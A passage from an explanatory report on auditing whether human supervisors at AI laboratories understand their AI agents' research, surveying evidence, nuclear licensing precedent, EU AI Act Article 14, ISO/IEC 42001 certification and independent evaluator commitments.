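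These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that audits would improve outcomes. The closest evidence Bodkin and colleagues cite is a 2014 study of three software projects, in which greater participation in code review was associated with fewer defects after release. A laboratory could test the link by following audited contributions for a year and comparing the rates of serious defects in those that passed and those that failed. If the rates were similar, the case for stopping releases would be weaker. But at a 10% failure rate, 22 audits would produce only about two failures, so several laboratories would probably have to pool their results.

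### What laboratories have to do now

Some industries already require people to prove what they know. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses individual reactor operators and publishes standards for examining them. This is a precedent for making dangerous work depend on the knowledge of particular people. But Bodkin and colleagues note that such rules cover systems built on well-understood principles, which is much less true of AI models. A reactor also changes slowly, while the lead's training recipe may change every week, so a licence would go out of date quickly unless somebody kept testing her on recent work.

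European law comes closest to requiring that supervisors understand the systems they oversee. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits, but it doesn't define how much understanding is enough. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) criticises such rules for requiring a human overseer without specifying what makes that person competent, and recommends tracking over time how well people perform without AI.

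The scope of Article 14 is a bigger limitation for automated research. The article applies to high-risk systems, a legal category based mainly on a system's use, such as medical care or recruitment, which would not normally include a laboratory's internal research pipeline. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. More generally, Bodkin and colleagues point out that rules which begin at public release don't cover earlier research, and laboratories use their newest models internally before releasing them.

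Voluntary certification doesn't show that supervisors know enough. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard requires auditors to check that a company has certain management processes, but not that its staff understand the research.

In September 2026, both companies also committed to working with independent evaluators with access similar to that of employees. These commitments are voluntary, though Anthropic has called for governments to make them compulsory. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither commitment includes testing what people understand, but evaluators with such access could carry out comprehension audits.

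METR's separate study at Anthropic that autumn shows that such access is practical. METR's staff spent about 1,100 hours there (2.5 people × 11 weeks × 40 hours), slightly more than auditors would spend in the proposed pilot. But they measured the speed of the research, not whether the researchers understood their agents' work.
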